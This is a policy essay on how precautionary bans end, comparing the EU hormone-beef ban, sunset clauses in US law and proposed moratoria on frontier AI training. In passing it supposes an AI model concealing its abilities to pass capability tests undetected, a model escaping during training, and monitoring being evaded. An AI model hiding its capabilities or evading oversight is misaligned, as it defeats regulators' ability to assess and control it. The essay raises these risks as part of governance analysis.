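But the duty to review has limits. A measure can remain in force for decades if honest research stays inconclusive. The European Commission also tells officials to take account of the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable, so a few respected dissenters may be enough to keep the evidence inconclusive. A provisional measure does not lapse when a government fails to review it. Another country has to complain to the WTO, which cannot repeal the measure even if the complaint succeeds.

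### Hormones in beef

The dispute over hormone-treated beef shows how such a review can turn out. Many American ranchers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster on less feed. The European Community banned the use of hormones for growth in the 1980s, after a scandal over residues in veal, and stopped imports of treated beef in January 1989.

The United States and Canada complained to the WTO and won in January 1998. The Appellate Body found that Europe had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment, but it still left considerable room for precaution. The European Commission notes that the Appellate Body rejected an earlier ruling that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and show a minimum level of risk. Europe could not rely on Article 5.7, however, because it had said its ban was not provisional.

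The EU kept the ban and accepted the penalty. From July 1999 the United States imposed extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a smaller amount. Meanwhile the EU paid for 17 studies. In 2003 it passed a law that permanently banned one hormone, oestradiol, which its scientific advisers considered a cause of cancer. The law banned the other five provisionally while the EU looked for more complete information.

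In 2008 the Appellate Body could not decide whether the new law complied with WTO rules. The following year the two sides agreed that the EU would import more untreated beef and the United States would reduce its duties. The ban was still in force in 2025, so five of the hormones had been under a "provisional" ban for more than 20 years.

Reviewing the ban therefore changed its legal basis but did not end it. The ban's survival is only partly evidence of inertia, since European legislators voted for the restrictions again in 2003 and many consumers still opposed hormone-treated meat. The ban also caused Europeans fairly little hardship, because they could buy other beef. But calling the ban "provisional" did not by itself bring its end any closer, because the EU could seek more evidence, find it inconclusive and keep the ban in place.

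The United States is sometimes more cautious than Europe. Sunstein cites research showing that it was stricter about mad cow disease. Which risks a government treats with precaution seems to depend on its politics as well as on the evidence.

### The principle in the debate over frontier AI

In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for large-scale risks that nobody can yet assess fully. The code's version of the principle is close to the Commission's. Developers have to assess and reduce the risks of their models, but may continue training if they judge the remaining risks acceptable.

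A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, took a stricter line that October. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This is a prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, with the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield's objection to case-by-case regulation supports a similar approach.

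The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a moratorium. The ban goes beyond the Wingspread statement, because only a new law could lift it, whatever the evidence. The moratorium could end without any evidence that training was safe, but developers would then need authorisation, much as drug companies do.

Opponents usually stress the harm that precaution can do. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That harm is real, and every version of the precautionary principle except the strictest would have a government weigh it. But for people who think the possible loss is extinction, it is enough reason to reject a ban only if the danger is very small or a ban would do little to reduce it.

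The most important difference between these proposals for a ban's reversibility is how much scientific disagreement can remain when the ban is lifted. Under the Commission's approach, a credible minority of scientists can help justify a restriction, but politicians may still lift it if they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Under the October statement, a large enough minority could keep the ban in force even if most scientists thought superintelligence was safe. The statement does not define how large a minority that would take.

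## How a ban can be written so that it can end

Anyone who drafts a ban also decides how it will end, even if only by leaving the subject out. Premise 4 holds that no drafting can reliably make a ban end once its reasons have gone. Three questions bring out most of what an exit condition will do:

1. Who has to act before the restriction ends?
2. What happens if nobody acts?
3. Can anyone produce the required evidence while the restriction is in force?

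### The exits in current proposals

Some proposals restrict training itself, and others restrict what training needs or leads to. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March as S. 4214, would require companies to stop building and upgrading AI data centres. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 would require developers to join a federal testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to committee in September 2025 and has one cosponsor from each party, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

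Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who must act to end it | If nobody acts | Can the evidence be produced meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | Nobody | Companies may resume after six months | None required |
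| Statement of October 2025 | Not specified | The prohibition stays | Partly |
| Data-centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Congress and the president | The moratorium stays | None required, but Congress must pass other laws |
| Sanders–Casar pause (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | The president, the Senate and a new department | The pause stays | None required, but the department must have staff and rules |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | Congress and the president | The ban stays | No evidence is enough without a new law |
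| British superintelligence bill | Parliament | The ban stays | No evidence is enough without a new law |
| Testing programme (S. 2938) | Nobody | The programme ends after seven years | None required, though the tests would produce some |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days | Yes, because the model already exists |

### Halts that end by themselves

The 2023 letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", which would have left each company to decide whether to wait longer. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly, but it didn't say how long the moratorium should last, so a request for six months could have led to a law with no end date.

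Amodei's waiting period does well on all three questions. Researchers could study the finished model during the wait, and companies could start using it for further development afterwards unless the agency intervened. During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. If the law didn't limit extensions, an agency could turn the wait into a lasting ban, but it would have to make a new decision for each extension.

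An agency would also make the wait easier to check. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The agency would still need good information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues that they have fallen short, partly to protect trade secrets.

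When a law is written to expire, the prohibition has to end on the same day as any programme needed to comply with it. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that has not passed a federal test, but only the testing programme has an end date. When the programme closes, no new model can pass the test, so the law accidentally becomes a permanent ban on releasing new models.

### Halts that wait for somebody to act

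S. 4214 would keep the data-centre moratorium in force until Congress had passed laws on three subjects. Under these laws, the government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and local communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so the moratorium would continue if Congress passed all the safeguards without that provision.

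These conditions cannot bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium in a single sentence without passing any of the safeguards. Their effect would be political, because opponents of repeal could point to any conditions that had not been met. The bill requires quarterly reports on each data centre's water, power, noise, wages and subsidies, but not on whether AI systems have become safer. It also bars exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The export ban has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium unless Congress repealed it too.

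The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Filling a new agency's posts can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted to change the agency first. If "fully staffed" meant that every post was filled, the pause might never end, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

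On the other hand, this condition gives opponents of the pause a reason to meet it. A president who disliked the law could end the pause sooner by appointing people to the department quickly and having them write lenient rules, whereas leaving the department empty would prolong it. Supporters of the bill might therefore have more reason to worry that the pause will end too soon than that it will last too long.

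A deadline for the rules would help against delay. American courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, though they cannot order the Senate to confirm a secretary. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update lead-paint standards that the agency had agreed to reconsider eight years earlier.

The October 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support before a ban is lifted, but does not specify who would decide whether either existed. A law based on it could name a panel of scientists in advance and require, say, 80 percent of them to agree. It could treat a referendum or a vote in Congress as the test of public support. Most of the disagreement would then be about who sat on the panel. Evidence would also be hard to get, because the scientists would be judging a system that nobody had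 built. They could learn something from theory and from weaker models, but perhaps not enough to agree.

The permanent parts of the bills can be ended only by repeal, which for the British bill takes an ordinary majority in Parliament. In the American bill, the department can approve only systems below the threshold for the permanent ban, so much depends on where that threshold is set. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and a regulator might have argued that some existing models already did. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat humans in most domains, which leaves the department more room to let training resume.

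### How supporters of a long halt expect it to end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wants a worldwide halt lasting decades, but not a permanent one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's founder and its president say they expect any monitoring to fail eventually, either because training methods improve or because someone manages to evade it. They also argue that keeping humanity at its present level would be a poor choice even if it were possible, and guess that doing so would take draconian control over what people think and do.

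MIRI hopes to use the time a ban provides to make people intelligent enough to build a safe superintelligence on the first attempt. It wants researchers who judge their own ideas so well that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time unless it actually would.

This exit does well on the third question, since research on human biology doesn't require a frontier model. But it would be slow: if the technology were ready in ten years and the first children needed 25 years to grow up and train, they would start work on the problem in about 2061. A treatment that worked on adults would be faster but is even more speculative.

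MIRI's exit from an AI ban may also depend on lifting another ban, because most countries with a relevant policy prohibit pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Parents in the United States are allowed to choose among unedited embryos, but Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing for IQ would add only about 2.5 points with the genetic knowledge of the time.

Then somebody would have to decide to end the halt. The title of MIRI's draft treaty says it is meant to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that the time for it could come. If ending the halt required every member's agreement, any one government could keep it in force for all the others. If a simple majority were enough, small countries could outvote the states that had the most to lose from a mistake. And if the new researchers were far more intelligent than everyone else, governments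 would have to trust arguments that their own advisers could not fully check.

### Do sunset clauses end laws?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to pass a renewal to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise have to pass a repeal to end it. In a Senate where bills need 60 votes to pass, 45 supporters of a ban could block its repeal but would be 15 votes short of renewing it.

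The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they will know more when they vote again. Sofia Ranchordás, another law professor, made a similar case for fast-changing technologies in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). But she warned that legislators often add sunset clauses to win votes for a bill and then neglect to evaluate the law properly before renewing it.

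A ban with a time limit can expire or be renewed repeatedly, as two American gun laws show. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The House had passed an earlier version by only 216 votes to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to a bill, but then rejected the bill for other reasons. The House never voted on an extension. The ban expired that September, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, and Congress has not restored it. A 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors cannot find also had a ten-year limit. It had support from both parties, and Congress has renewed it each time it was due to expire.

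A sunset clause can end even a law that almost everyone supports. Federal rules that required about 3,200 American chemical plants to guard their most dangerous materials against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator objected to a quick vote. Two years later, Congress had still not restored them.

Other temporary laws have become permanent. California adopted a five-year moratorium on human reproductive cloning in 1997 and replaced it with a permanent ban in 2002. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed briefly in 2015, came back with tighter limits on collecting phone records, and lapsed again in 2020 when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms.

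The restriction on embryo research is the clearest case of a law that has survived despite needing renewal every year. Since 1996 a clause in the health department's yearly budget has barred the department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Governments of both parties have kept the clause for three decades but softened it by interpretation. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that it could pay for research on stem cells if others had used private money to extract them from embryos, and a federal appeals court accepted a similar reading in 2011.

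Texas applies the idea to whole agencies. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies close on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency first. The legislature has abolished more than 90 agencies this way, though it transferred the work of more than half of them to other bodies. Politicians can also use the deadlines as leverage. In 2017 a bill to save the Texas Medical Board and four other boards failed because the lieutenant governor was using it to bargain for unrelated laws, and the governor had to call a special session to keep doctors' licensing going.

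These cases are too few, and too well known, to show how often sunset clauses end laws. But they suggest that the way a law comes up for renewal matters as much as the date. The embryo clause is a few lines in a budget that Congress has to pass, so keeping it takes almost no effort. The rifle ban and the chemical rules needed their own votes or a place in another bill, and they expired. If drafters want Congress to seriously reconsider an AI moratorium, they should require a separate vote on its renewal. Congress could avoid that vote by changing the law, but it would have to do so openly.

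The length of each term matters too. Suppose AI remains dangerous for 20 years, and each time a moratorium comes up for renewal there is a 90 percent chance that Congress renews it. With two-year terms, it has to survive nine votes and has only a 39 percent chance of lasting as long as the danger. With five-year terms it faces three votes, and the chance is 73 percent. Now suppose the danger has passed and Congress has an even chance of letting the moratorium lapse at each vote. It will last another three years on average with two-year terms and seven and a half with five-year terms. (The numbers are invented, but any choice of term involves the same trade-off.)

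Opponents of AI regulation use sunset clauses as well. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States would regain that power automatically unless Congress renewed the restriction, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

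### Reviews, triggers and licences

A duty to review a ban requires officials to reconsider it but does not change what happens if they do nothing. The EU reviewed its ban on hormones in beef and kept it. A review has more force if its conclusion takes effect automatically.

An AI ban could be written to end using the method Congress used to close military bases. Legislators had protected bases in their own districts for years, even when the armed forces wanted to close them. In each of five rounds from 1988, an independent commission drew up a single list of closures, which took effect unless Congress passed a law rejecting the whole list. Congress never rejected one, and more than 350 installations closed. An AI ban could similarly end 90 days after a panel certified that safety research had met standards written into the law, unless Congress voted to keep the ban. No single official would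 have to take the blame for lifting it. However, the panel would have a much harder job than the base commission, because people do not agree about how to measure the safety of AI.

A capability trigger restricts a system only when it reaches a specified level of ability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country build AI above a given level of ability. Training below that level remains legal, so most work can continue without anyone lifting the restriction. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's version would let the authorities block the training or release of a model that lacked the safeguards its abilities required. A developer could end the restriction by improving the safeguards, as OpenAI did in Italy.

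A capability trigger works only if someone notices when a system reaches the specified level. Developers would need to test unfinished versions during training, and a model that concealed its abilities could pass that level undetected. A computation threshold is cruder but harder to evade. A law could use both, requiring regulators to monitor training runs above a computation threshold and stop those that reach the capability level.

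Licensing forbids an activity in general and permits it case by case. Each application forces somebody to make a decision, which a simple ban never does. The most important detail is whether the applicant may go ahead if the regulator does not answer. American drug law has a rule of each kind. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

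AI proposals differ in the same way. The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill requires approval, so a slow department would hold up development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan in which a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore protect people only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up.

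The White House cannot currently create either system. According to Mondaq, an executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The case against easy exits

If companies know when a ban will end, they can buy chips, collect data and design a training run during the halt, then start on the day it ends. All of them would have the same reason to start immediately, so safety researchers could face several much larger models within months. This adds to the compute overhang that any halt might create. One benefit of a known end date is that a company expecting to resume in two years would probably keep its training teams together.

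Rivals may not trust a halt that could soon end. Suppose the United States stops frontier training for three years and asks China to do the same. Chinese leaders would know that Congress might not renew the law, so they would have a reason to keep their projects ready to restart, perhaps in secret. American officials would suspect this and have less reason to renew. A permanent ban would be more reassuring because it would be harder to reverse, which is also why it worries its critics.

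The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years from 1970 because several countries that were giving up nuclear weapons did not want to be bound indefinitely. After that, the members had to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. By then they had had time to see how well other members kept their promises. A provisional arrangement can therefore become a lasting one even when it includes a review date.

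The disagreement may involve more than worries about rivals. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it. If he would, better inspections and commitments might change his mind about a halt. If he would still object because he thinks AI's benefits are too great to give up, only a reliable way to end the pause would help.

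The last problem is that a law can lapse at a bad time. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension. It expired in February 2026, during the war in Ukraine, with no successor ready. An AI moratorium might similarly expire during a budget fight or a dispute with China. Even a two-month gap could do permanent damage if a company trained a dangerous model and published its parameters before Congress restored the moratorium.

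### Which designs answer which objection

| Worry | Design that helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The ban lasts because nobody acts | A sunset clause with a separate vote on renewal | A ban that is still needed may lapse |
| Officials fear the blame for lifting it | A panel whose finding takes effect unless the legislature objects | Disputes over who sits on the panel |
| Nobody can gather evidence during the ban | Licences for small, closely guarded training runs | A model might escape during training |
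| Companies prepare for a sudden restart | A limit that rises in steps | Some restrictions outlast the ban |
| Rivals expect the halt to end early | Long terms, with renewal dates agreed between countries | The halt is harder to end |
| The ban lapses in a crisis | A licensing rule that remains when the ban ends | The regulator may never grant a licence |

Some of these designs work well together. Congress could prohibit training runs above 10²⁵ operations for five years, with a separate vote on renewal. If the prohibition lapsed, developers would still need a licence for each run above the limit, and the limit would double about every seven months, rising roughly tenfold in two years. Companies would gain little by stockpiling chips for the day the prohibition ended, and frontier training would still be regulated if Congress missed the vote. To keep licensing from becoming a de facto ban,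 the law could require the regulator to publish its standards in advance and to give reasons for each refusal, which a court could review.

This would not satisfy Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who doubt that any regulator can tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, a licence offers little protection once the ban lapses, and the ban should stay in force until Congress votes to end it. Congress could make sure that vote takes place by using a procedure it sometimes writes into laws, which brings a proposal to the floor by a deadline and lets a simple majority of senators pass it. The ban would continue if Congress did nothing, but 41 senators could not block its repeal. The president could still veto a repeal.

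The two parts of the Sanders–Casar bill could therefore end in different ways. The pause on training above 10²⁵ operations is a good candidate for a sunset clause, because it covers many systems that may turn out to be safe, and Congress could probably correct an early lapse if licensing continued. An accidental lapse of the ban on superintelligence could be impossible to correct, so its supporters could reasonably refuse an expiry date and still accept a guaranteed vote on repeal every few years.
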